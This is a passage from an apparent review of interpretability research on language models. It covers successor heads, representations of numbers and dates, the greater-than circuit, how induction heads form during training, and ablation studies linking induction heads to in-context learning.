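Gould and colleagues also tracked successor scores through training and saw no phase change like the one for induction heads. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that successor heads emerge after similar amounts of training in Pythia models of different sizes. These findings are compatible, since a gradual rise can begin after about the same amount of training in every model.

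### Separating place from sequence

The tokens "two", "second", "Tuesday" and "February" all come second in their sequences. Gould and colleagues proposed that the first MLP's output for such a token $t$ is roughly a sum of two vectors,

$$\text{MLP}_0(W_E\, t) \approx v_{\text{index}} + v_{\text{domain}}$$

where $v_{\text{index}}$ represents the token's place and $v_{\text{domain}}$ represents the sequence it belongs to. If this is right, the index part of "three" plus the domain part of "Monday" should behave like "Wednesday". They found that a linear projection could separate the two parts, and that the separation carried over to Roman numerals, which aren't among the eight sequences.

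A head that reads such vectors can apply one rule to every sequence, moving the index forward by one and leaving the domain unchanged. The mistakes that Ameisen and Batson saw in two heads fit this account, because both were evidently better at advancing the index than at staying in the same sequence. For the input "1", their best head gave the highest score to "2", but "two", "second" and "February" also scored well. The second head often picked the wrong sequence from the same broad category.

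Ameisen and Batson also used independent component analysis to look for patterns that recur across the OV tables of all the model's heads. One pattern was succession with some mixing between related sequences, such as months and their abbreviations. Others only favoured or suppressed a whole category, regardless of an item's place in its sequence. A successor head could combine the two kinds of pattern.

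### Features for the last digit

Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the first MLP's outputs to find out what the index part contains. They found features for the remainder after division by 10, which they call mod-10 features. The feature for remainder 3, $f_3$, covers 3, 13 and 23. If the sequences share their index vectors, $f_3$ should also cover "third" and "March".

Two other methods led to the same conclusion. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the vectors, identified the remainder after division by 10 for 94 of 102 tokens held out from training. Random guessing would get about 10 right. Some individual neurons in the first MLP also responded to particular remainders.

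A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so Gould and colleagues edited the features and looked at what the head did. Normally, the successor head turns "fifth" into "sixth". They changed its input to

$$\text{MLP}_0(W_E\,\text{"fifth"}) - f_5 + f_7$$

This should replace the place "five" with "seven" and keep the information that the token is an ordinal word. The head then favoured "eighth".

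The same kind of edit worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29, but in only 53% for months. It failed for days and letters. This may be partly because remainders are ambiguous in some sequences. Every number from 20 to 29 has its own remainder, but January and November share $f_1$, and February and December share $f_2$. With 26 letters, each remainder corresponds to two or three letters. Ambiguity can't explain the failure for days, because each of the seven days has its own remainder. The head must use some other information about days, or its features for days must differ from those for numbers.

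The head is also biased towards larger numbers, which a remainder alone can't produce. For example, $f_5$ alone doesn't determine whether 14 or 24 is larger than the head's input. Ameisen and Batson saw something similar in their best head, which almost always lowered the logits of earlier items in the same sequence. The vectors must therefore contain some information about size or order besides the last digit.

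### Numbered lists and other text

Gould and colleagues next looked at what one successor head in a Pythia model does on the kind of text the model was trained on. It was important for low loss on examples of succession, but it also did other things:

- It helped to complete acronyms.
- It predicted numbers greater than one it attended to, without favouring the immediate successor.
- It copied the token it attended to.

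The greater-than behaviour could come from the bias just described. The acronym behaviour is harder to connect with counting, so at least part of what this head does is probably unrelated to succession. The name "successor head" describes what its weights do to certain tokens and doesn't cover everything it does in ordinary text.

Gould and colleagues found that, in all 64 numbered-list prompts, the successor head had the largest direct effect of any head on the logit of the correct next number. This is strong evidence that the head takes part in continuing the list, but it doesn't show that the model needs it. The ranking leaves out MLPs, which could contribute more, and heads that act indirectly, such as one that finds the last number in the list. If the successor head were removed, later components might also make up for much of the loss, as happens when the name movers in GPT-2 small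 are removed.

Ablation tests more directly whether a head is necessary. In Ameisen and Batson's model, ablating the best successor head also had the largest effect. However, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that removing candidate heads chosen by attention pattern had very uneven effects in three models with about a billion active parameters.

### Continuing a sequence in GPT-2 and Llama-2

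A successor head needs other parts of the model to direct it to the right token. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) independently found such a head while tracing how GPT-2 small continues numerals, number words and months. They put the sequences inside text, as in a prompt that gives February, March and April as the birth months of three people and has the model fill in the month for a fourth. They removed heads and MLPs one at a time and kept only those the model needed to retain at least 80% of its performance, measured as the logit difference between the correct answer and the last item shown.

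Three heads in the resulting circuit have fairly clear roles:

1. Head 4.4 detects neighbouring members of a sequence. It linked months that were in order, but not numerals in random order.
2. Head 7.11 brings this information to the end of the prompt, where it attends more to recent members than to earlier ones.
3. Head 9.1 attends strongly to the last member. It increments most numerals from 1 to 97 by its weights, with a score of about 87%.

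Similar heads were found in Llama-2-7B, using sequences with no other words between their items. The table gives the drop in performance from removing a single head from the circuit.

| Model and head | Role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small 0.1 | Duplicate-token head in the name circuit | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| GPT-2 small 4.4 | Detects members of a sequence | 33% | 34% | 73% |
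| GPT-2 small 7.11 | Brings them to the last position | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| GPT-2 small 9.1 | Successor | 35% | 28% | 43% |
| Llama-2-7B 5.25 | Detects members of a sequence | 29% | 21% | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B 20.17 | Successor | 57% | 40% | 27% |

Head 9.1 matters, but it never ranks higher than third among the GPT-2 heads. In Llama-2-7B, the successor head has the largest effect in all three tasks. Its score from the weights is 33%, far above the average for the model's heads (0.46%) but below Gould and colleagues' cut-off of 50%. If the two scores are comparable, that cut-off would have excluded the most important head in this circuit.

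In GPT-2 small, removing the MLP in layer 9 reduced performance by more than 90%. Lan and colleagues also applied the unembedding to the residual stream after each step, and for most prompts the correct answer ranked first only after this MLP. They concluded that the MLP does most of the incrementing, while head 9.1 may just boost the result or act as a backup. However, an MLP runs after the attention heads in its own layer and receives their output, so head 9.1 might supply a weak version of the answer that the MLP then strengthens. The correct answer would then also rank first only after the MLP.

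Lan and colleagues also removed all the heads in a sequence circuit from Llama-2-7B at once. The model then failed on 98 to 100% of two-digit additions, compared with about 33% when they removed random components instead. It failed just as often on sequences that rise in steps of 2, 3, 10 or 100. Counting and addition therefore seem to share components. But each circuit has 80 to 100 components, so this is weak evidence about whether the successor head itself helps with addition.

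### The greater-than circuit

Head 9.1 had already appeared in a study of a different number task, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). The study used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. GPT-2 small gave later years a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than it gave years up to and including the start year.

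To find the circuit, Hanna and colleagues used path patching with sentences whose start year ended in 01. A component that receives this input will push the model towards any year after 01, so patching shows whether the component normally uses the real start year. They found seven heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11. The probability difference was still 72.7 points when only the circuit's paths received the real year, but it fell to −36.6 when everything except the circuit received it.

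The heads attend to the start year, 32 in the example, and their outputs generally raise the logit of "32". The MLPs do the comparison. Those in layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year, and the one in layer 11 mainly raises the logits of roughly the first 50 years. No single neuron can make the comparison alone, because its effect on the logits changes only in strength, not in shape. But the ten most important neurons in layer 10 together roughly computed greater-than.

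Three of the seven heads, 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9, are induction heads. This makes sense because the sentence ends in "17", and the earlier "17" was followed by "32". The words "the year" before "17" also repeat. Head 5.1 prefers longer repeats, which may explain why it is part of this circuit but not the name circuit. Head 9.1 also passes information to the MLP in layer 9, which Lan and colleagues found essential for continuing sequences. The same two components therefore contribute both when the answer must be exactly one higher and when any larger number is correct.

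GPT-2 small used the same circuit when given a sentence in which something "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", with YY standing for two digits. It still predicted a later year, even though the correct year would be earlier, so the circuit isn't a general ability to compare numbers.

Hanna and colleagues also found that the vectors for start years, reduced to two dimensions, were arranged in numerical order along a curve. When they removed those dimensions, the model did almost as well as before. An orderly arrangement of numbers may look like part of the computation even when the model doesn't rely on it.

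### Numbers as circles and a helix

Since 2024, several groups have described language models' representations of numbers as waves rather than as separate features for each remainder. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports strong components with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of number tokens. A component with period 10 has the same value for 3, 13 and 23, and one with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

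Kantamneni and Tegmark combined such components with a straight line. In their description, the vector for a number $a$ is

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ places these nine coordinates in the residual stream. Each pair of cosine and sine puts the number on a circle, and the first coordinate stretches the circles into a helix.

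They tested this in GPT-J on additions such as "$a+b=$", by patching the vector for the correct $a$ into a prompt with a different $a$. The actual vector raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34, and the one calculated from the helix raised it by 7.21. A vector calculated from a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. Without the helix's straight line, the increase was still 6.83, so most of the helix's effect on addition comes from the circles.

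For numbers, the circles refine the mod-10 account more than they correct it. Any function of a number's last digit can be written as a constant plus waves with periods of 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2, so ten separate features and a set of circles can carry exactly the same information. Subtracting $f_5$ and adding $f_7$ moves a number forward by two. This is a rotation of 72 degrees on the circle with period 10, 144 degrees on the circle with period 5, and a full turn on the circle with period 2, since 5 and 7 are both odd.

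Unlike ten separate features, the waves encode which remainders are neighbours, because they place the digits on a circle where a single rotation takes every digit to the next one. $W_{OV}$ is a linear map, so it could carry out this rotation for all digits at once. The helix also contains a straight line and a circle with period 100, neither of which depends only on the last digit. They could supply the information about size behind the successor head's bias towards larger numbers, although Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't test this.

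Periodic components alone are weak evidence that a model can use the last digit. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They trained a Transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM had the larger peak at period 10, but a linear probe could read the last digit well only from the Transformer, scoring 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For the LSTM, the probe did no better than chance, because numbers with the same last digit varied too much in the directions that should have separated the digits. Gould and colleagues' probe and edits are therefore better evidence than a spectrum would have been.

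### Circles of days and months

Days and months are harder to explain with the mod-10 account because they repeat after 7 and 12 items. If Monday counts as 1, Sunday has the feature $f_7$, and moving to $f_8$ leads to a day that doesn't exist. December has $f_2$, the same as February, so under this account its successor should be March. If the seven days are instead placed on a circle, a rotation of about 51 degrees moves each day to the next, including Sunday to Monday.

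In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B by grouping similar features of sparse autoencoders. They then tested models on questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. In its early layers, changing only the token's position on the circle, with the rest of the vector set to its average, had nearly as much effect as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 got only 8 weekday and 10 month questions right despite having the circles, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can do arithmetic with it.

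The circles also seem to consist of separate points. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" shifted the vector for Monday towards Tuesday, which suggested that positions between two days represent times in between. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured this shift in Llama-3.1-8B and found that it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When Gupta and colleagues moved the vector steadily around the circle, the model's predictions changed little near each day and quickly in between. This would not hinder a successor head, which only has to map each day to the next.

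A model that represents months on a circle may still add them as ordinary base-10 numbers. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The addition happens at the last position in layer 18, where the vectors contain waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. A reliable circle of months does not appear at that position until layers 22 to 25.

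The best evidence comes from patching between tasks. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the vector that holds the answer in a month question and inserted it into an ordinary addition. In over 60% of cases the model then gave the sum, such as 14, or the sum plus 100. It distinguished 3 from 15, although both stand for March and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months. This is compatible with the findings of Engels and colleagues, who changed the vector at the word for the day or month. At that word, the circle can identify the month before the model converts it into a number.

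The newer work leaves the mod-10 account mostly intact for numbers but shows it is incomplete for days and months, where Gould and colleagues' edits also worked worst. It doesn't establish which representation a successor head uses for days and months, because the experiments of Engels and Feucht are about adding a number given in the prompt. An MLP largely does this addition in Llama-3.1-8B, while a successor head always moves forward by one. The two accounts make different predictions for Sunday and December. When Llama-3.1-8B adds no more than one full cycle, most of its errors are on questions that pass the end of the cycle, such as the month two months after December.

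## How induction heads form in training (2022 to 2026)

Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads appear within a short window of training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, even though each training step changes a model's weights only slightly. The usual explanation is that the parts of the circuit are of little use without each other. Copying a token's identity one position forward doesn't lower the loss if no later head reads the copy, and a later head can't match on the copy before it exists. Training therefore strengthens each part only weakly until the others have started to form.

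### Why parts that need each other appear suddenly

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate this with three vectors that affect the loss only through their product. The effect is already visible with three single numbers and the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

Gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate $bc(1-abc)$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, each initially grows at a rate of only about 0.01. They take about 8.1 units of time to reach 0.5, and the loss falls by less than a quarter. They reach 0.9 only 1.4 units later, when the loss is 7% of its initial value. If $b$ and $c$ are instead fixed at 1, $a$ grows at the rate $1-a$, and the loss falls with no plateau.

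Singh and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a two-layer attention-only network. Each training sequence showed two images of handwritten characters with their labels, then a third image from the same class as one of them. The labels were random in every sequence, so the network had to read the answer from the context. It first learned to guess between the two labels shown, which gave 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%.

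They then retrained the network with one second-layer head active, and clamped parts of the computation to their ideal values from the start:

| Clamped from the start | Loss on the rest |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| Everything the first layer does | Drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
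| The first layer and copying | Nearly smooth |
| The first layer and matching | Smooth |

The network seems to have three parts to learn: the first layer, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label. It learns each one smoothly when it already has the other two. Either matching or copying can be the bottleneck, although earlier work had mostly concentrated on matching and assumed that copying was easy. Of the two, only matching took longer to learn with more image classes, and only copying took longer with more labels. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might therefore delay induction heads in language models, though they didn't test this.

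The full network had eight heads in its second layer, and all of them came to behave somewhat like induction heads. The strongest head alone got about 98% of answers right, and so did the other seven together. A single head was enough to learn the task, but it took longer. The extra heads seem to make learning faster even though the finished network doesn't need them.

### The output comes first

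In several toy models, the parts of the induction circuit form in roughly the reverse of the order in which the circuit uses them. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) generated text from the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare, except that in each sequence a few "trigger" characters were always followed by a character chosen for that sequence. When the triggers were the same in every sequence, a two-layer Transformer predicted the characters that followed them with over 99% accuracy, compared with about 55% for a one-layer Transformer.

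Bietti and colleagues then simplified the model and froze some of its matrices for the first 300 iterations. When they froze the output matrix of the second head, the attention matrices learned nothing. When they froze the attention matrices instead, the output matrix still learned the right associations, because an untrained head spreads its attention evenly and so writes an average of the context. That average always includes the correct character, so raising the logits of the characters in the context improves predictions. Once the output matrix does this, attending to the right position improves them further, and the second layer's matching can form. The previous-token head was the hardest to learn first. They also proved, for a simplified setup, that three gradient steps in this order are enough to build the circuit.

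Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reduced the process to three parameters. The task gives $N$ items with labels, drawn from $M$ possible labels, and asks for the label of a repeated item. In Reddy's simplified model the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\!\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (M-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

$$z = \frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,\xi, \qquad z' = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,\xi, \qquad y = \alpha\,\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+N}$$

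Here $\beta$ is the strength of attention to the previous token, $\alpha$ the strength of matching, and $\xi$ how well the output layer reads labels. The term with $z$ covers the wrong labels in the context, and the term with $z'$ covers labels that aren't in it. All three parameters start at zero, where only $\xi$ has a gradient. As $\xi$ grows, the model rules out labels that aren't in the context. With 8 labels shown out of 32, this can lower the loss from $\log 32 = 3.47$ nats to $\log 8 = 2.08$ at best. The gradient on $\alpha$ grows with $\xi$, and the gradient on $\beta$ grows with $\alpha$, so after this slow phase $\alpha$ and $\beta$ rise quickly and the loss drops sharply, in what Reddy calls a cliff.

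If every possible label appears in the context, guessing among the labels in the context is no better than guessing among all labels, and $\xi$ has no gradient at the start. Reddy tested this case in a small network with an idealised induction head. Two of six runs reached the in-context solution, and the other four converged to a worse one.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained Transformers on sequences made up of two or three different symbols. Each sequence had its own random table of how likely one symbol was to follow another. The best way to predict the next symbol is to count what followed earlier occurrences of the current one. The Transformers first gave every symbol equal probability, then used the symbols' overall frequencies in the context, and finally switched rapidly to counting pairs. In calculations on a minimal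 model, the second layer again learned before the first, but the evidence from the actual Transformers was less clear. The calculations also predicted, and the Transformers confirmed, that the first layer would favour looking back by any odd number of tokens on the way to the solution, although only looking back by one is useful.

Partial solutions seem to have had different effects in these two studies. Guessing among the labels shown helped the induction head form in Reddy's study, whereas counting frequencies seemed to delay it in Edelman and colleagues' study. Their models learned faster when they changed the data so that overall frequencies were useless. Both results can be right. Guessing among labels trains the output layer, which the induction head needs anyway. In Edelman and colleagues' minimal model, counting frequencies goes with a first layer that attends to the current token,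 and that layer has to learn to attend to the previous token instead.

The evidence for this order comes from toy tasks, and measurements on language models don't settle it. In a 125-million-parameter model trained on web text, prefix matching and copying scores jumped at about the same time. But the copying score is high only if the head already attends to the right token, so it would have stayed low until then even if the head had learned its output part earlier.

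### A proof in 19 dimensions

Earlier proofs mostly dealt with models trained one layer at a time. Muşat and colleagues analysed a model whose layers all learn together, on a task like Reddy's with $N$ item-label pairs. To simplify the proof, they used a Transformer in which each layer writes its output to a separate part of the residual stream and there are no learned value matrices. With $D$-dimensional vectors, this model has $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 if $D$ is 64. They proved that 19 numbers describe all of these weights throughout training.

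The proof uses symmetry. It assumes that rotating the item, label or position vectors doesn't change how likely the data are. The average gradient then has no preferred direction, and a block of weights that is unchanged by every rotation must be a multiple of the identity matrix. Blocks that handle positions can also contain a multiple of the fixed matrix that links each label's position to that of its item. There are 3 of these multiples in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output. Weights that start at zero already have this form, and every gradient step preserves it. The proof also assumes that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, but the weights had the predicted form after ordinary training on samples too.

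Only three of the 19 numbers became large, one for each part of the induction head. $\alpha$ is for attention from each label to the item before it, $\beta$ is for matching, and $\gamma$ is for the output. When Muşat and colleagues let only these three change, the head formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner.

They then proved that $\gamma$ always passes one half first, followed by $\beta$ and then $\alpha$, the order Bietti and colleagues had found. The proof also gives the timing. At first the second layer returns an average over the context, in which the correct label has a share of about $1/N$, so $\gamma$ takes time proportional to $N$. Learning $\beta$ takes time proportional to $N^2$, because the second layer must use what the untrained first layer retrieves, which is another average, and this reduces the signal to about $1/N^2$. After that, $\alpha$ gets a strong gradient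 and follows quickly. For long contexts, doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the whole head take about four times as long to form. This part of the proof needs further assumptions, including that all vectors are at right angles and that the question is always about the last pair.

In a follow-up, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extended the result to a wider class of tasks in which some pairs are worth memorising. In their example, "Turing" usually follows "Alan", but a text may be about the mathematician Alan Baker. For a two-layer model with one head per layer, the subspace now has 28 dimensions, and training mainly uses four of them. Three form the induction head, and the fourth stores memorised pairs and develops first. Once it has formed, the gradient on the induction head shrinks to a fraction

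$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$$

of what it would otherwise be, where $f_r$ is the share of questions about rare tokens and $f_v$ is how often a common token has an unusual partner. If both are 10%, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. Memorised pairs already give the right answer in the remaining 81% of cases, so those cases no longer train the induction head. Repeating the relevant pair has the opposite effect. If it occurs $b$ times in a long context, the gradient is about $b$ times as large.

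They also trained a three-layer model in which any two layers could form the circuit. The starting weights determined which two did. But a pair with large starting weights didn't always form the circuit, because the growth of one circuit could help or hinder another.

### Predicting the moment of formation

For models trained on natural text, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured when induction heads form instead of deriving it. They trained mostly two-layer models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size $B$, the number of texts per update, and the context size $C$, the number of tokens per text. The formation point was where the best head's prefix matching score began to climb. The number of updates up to that point was close to

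$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

For batches of 16 texts with 1,024 tokens each, the numerator is about 574,000, $16^{0.37}$ is 2.79 and $1{,}024^{0.62}$ is 73.5, so $U$ is about 2,800 updates. Each update uses 16,384 tokens, so the heads should begin to form after about 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size would take 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens. Doubling the context would take 35% fewer updates but 30% more tokens. The window that Olsson and colleagues found, at billions of tokens, is therefore specific to how they trained their models.

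Model size made no significant difference. Aoyama and colleagues trained models of up to 350 million parameters and also checked existing Pythia models of up to 7 billion. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but the counts span such a wide range that individual predictions can still be well off. Pythia used batches of 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens each, for which the equation predicts that induction begins to rise after about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) dates induction in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to about 6 billion tokens, after which different heads take over the role. Much of the gap may arise because that study dates induction to when a head passes a high threshold, while the equation predicts the start of the rise.

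The effect of context size looks like the opposite of the quadratic delay that Muşat and colleagues proved. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another synthetic task. A longer context makes the right token harder to find, but in natural text it also provides more repeated pairs and more predictions to learn from per update. Muşat and colleagues' task has one prediction per sequence, whatever the length, so a longer context only makes the search harder. Their quadratic law probably shouldn't be applied to language models.

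### How much repetition is enough

With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, Aoyama and colleagues' models formed no induction heads at all, presumably because such short texts seldom repeat a pair. To find out how much repetition a model needs, they generated text from the word-pair statistics of web pages and controlled two quantities. Frequency, $P_A$, is the share of tokens that are a second A in a sequence A B ... A. Reliability, $P_B$, is how often B then follows. After training 60 models, they fitted a boundary above which heads form:

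$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}$$

The formula gives a required reliability of 37% if 10% of tokens are such repeats, and 89% if 1% are. This boundary is approximate, since in the experiments with 10% repeats, heads formed at reliabilities of 30% and above but not at 20%.

Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed when frequency was 10% and reliability was 30%, but not when the two values were swapped, even though completed repeats made up 3% of tokens in both cases. This makes sense if a head that usually copies the wrong token does more harm than good.

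Repetition alone wasn't enough, however. In fully artificial text where each token was otherwise independent of the one before, no head developed a high prefix matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 90%, although other measures showed some induction-like behaviour. A realistic mix of common and rare words, or a vocabulary divided into categories, made a difference only close to the boundary.

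### Tracing heads to training texts

If induction heads form suddenly, perhaps the model has just come across some especially useful texts. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested this on Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimated each training sample's influence on a head with

$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta f$$

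where $z$ is the sample, $\theta$ are the head's own weights, $f$ measures how well the head performs induction, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. Roughly, a sample scores high if training on it moves the head's weights in a direction that improves induction. The estimate leaves out indirect effects, such as a sample that helps the previous-token head on which the induction head depends.

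They then retrained the models with the original data order and random seeds. Masking the gradients of the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Masking or duplicating random samples had almost no effect. The heads eventually reached similar scores in all cases, so the influential samples affect how fast the heads form more than how strong they finally become.

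The influential samples were spread evenly over training, not clustered just before the heads appeared. Chen and colleagues replaced the influential samples from updates 1,400 to 1,500, when the heads were forming, with influential samples from earlier or later in training. These worked much better than random replacements, whichever period they came from. The heads kept developing even with 95% of samples masked at random. This fits Aoyama and colleagues' equation, in which a batch one-twentieth the size needs only about three times as many updates.

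No particular text seems to trigger the change. Chen and colleagues conclude that progress accumulates steadily until it passes a threshold. The product of three numbers behaves the same way under a constant source of training signal, but Chen and colleagues didn't examine the parts of the circuit separately. The explanation that these parts interact still comes from toy models, though it is consistent with the results from language models.

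Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, program code, database records and a meaningless string repeated over and over. Repetition also mattered in Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, but there more of it made the scores rise faster without significantly changing when the rise began. Chen and colleagues added their samples around the time the heads were forming, when a faster rise is hard to distinguish from an earlier start.

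They also had a language model extract patterns from the influential samples and write programs to generate more text of the same kind. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10 to 16% at the end of the period studied. In the 160-million-parameter model, patterns from the 14-million-parameter model produced a gain of 10%, compared with 3% for the larger model's own patterns.

Changing the training data also affected in-context learning. The drop in loss from early to late tokens was smaller when Chen and colleagues held back the formation of induction heads and larger when they sped it up. They call this causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. It is stronger evidence than matching timing, but they intervened on the data and not on the heads alone. Repetitive text could also train other heads that use the context, and they acknowledge that such confounders remain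 possible.

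## Tests of the in-context learning claim in larger models (2024 to 2026)

Olsson and colleagues did no ablations in their largest models, and their in-context learning score doesn't measure few-shot learning. Since 2024, several groups have removed induction heads from models with up to 20 billion parameters and tested few-shot learning directly. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt call the older measure the token-loss difference, to avoid confusing it with few-shot learning. Induction heads matter for both, but the evidence is weaker for few-shot learning, especially when the answer doesn't appear in the prompt.

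### Removing induction heads from models with 8 and 20 billion parameters

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix matching score and mean-ablated the top 1% and 3%. That is about 10 and 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama, and about 23 and 69 of the 2,304 in InternLM2. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

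Their main tasks used made-up labels, so the models couldn't answer from general knowledge. In one task, alternating letters such as "X H X H" had the label "Foo" and random letters had the label "Bar". In another, the label depended on whether a pair of words named a fruit and an animal or a piece of furniture and a profession. Without examples, accuracy was about 50%. The table gives the percent accuracy with ten examples.

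| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% | Top 3% removed | Random 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

The largest drop from removing 1% of heads was 32 percentage points, for Llama on the letter task. InternLM2 lost less on that task. On word pairs, it lost slightly more than Llama with 1% of heads removed, but much less with 3% removed. However, when InternLM2 had to sort word pairs into four classes from 20 examples, removing the top 3% of heads cut its accuracy from 77.3% to 41.3%, while removing random heads cut it only to 73.1%.

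Crosbie and Shutova also kept the heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Doing this to 1% of Llama's heads gave 65.3% accuracy on the letter task, close to the 59.7% after removing them. In InternLM2, blocking hurt performance more than removal did. The effect therefore depends on this attention pattern and not on something unrelated that the same heads do. In the letter tasks, however, the blocked positions were only labels, colons and line breaks. Blocking them would disrupt a head that looks up earlier labels, whether or not it also copies ordinary repeated text.

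For ordinary classification tasks, the measure was how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, removing induction heads that made up 1% of Llama's heads reduced this gain by 64%. Removing random heads reduced it by 12%. For sentiment, removing the induction heads reduced the gain by 113%, so the examples now made the model slightly less accurate. For hate speech detection, the effect was not clearly different from that of removing random heads.

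Induction heads can also handle repetition that depends on context. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) arranged a few random tokens into several fixed chunks, such as "a b c" and "c b a", and repeated the chunks in random order. Here "b" has two possible successors, so attending equally to everything that followed it earlier isn't enough to predict the next token. In harder sequences, the chunks came in fixed groups. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to predict both kinds of sequence.

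Saanum and colleagues then zero-ablated all the induction heads in each model. The two smaller models fell to chance accuracy, while the largest stayed above chance but became much less accurate. Removing the same number of randomly chosen non-induction heads had little or no effect. Some induction heads in later layers had learned to attend to the successor from the right kind of chunk. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, one such head depended on a previous-token head in the previous layer. Without the previous-token head, the induction head still attended mostly to successors but almost always failed to distinguish them by chunk. The previous-token head must therefore pass on more than the identity of the previous token.

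Copying should also help a model recite a list. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on prompts containing lists of 14 letters, each given twice in a row. Removing induction heads hurt the models' recall of a new list more than removing random heads did.

In all of these experiments except some runs without examples, the correct answer already appears in the prompt, either as a label ("Foo" or "Bar") or as a letter in a list to be copied. Researchers call such tasks extractive. In an abstractive task, the answer doesn't appear in the prompt, so a head that only copies tokens can't supply it. For example, a prompt might give the capitals of Greece and China and then ask for Egypt's, without mentioning Cairo.

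### Heads that carry the task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found heads that seem to tell the rest of the model which task to do. They worked with GPT-J and proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the model on many few-shot prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms, and averaged each head's output.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task.
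3. They replaced one head's output on the shuffled prompt with its average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

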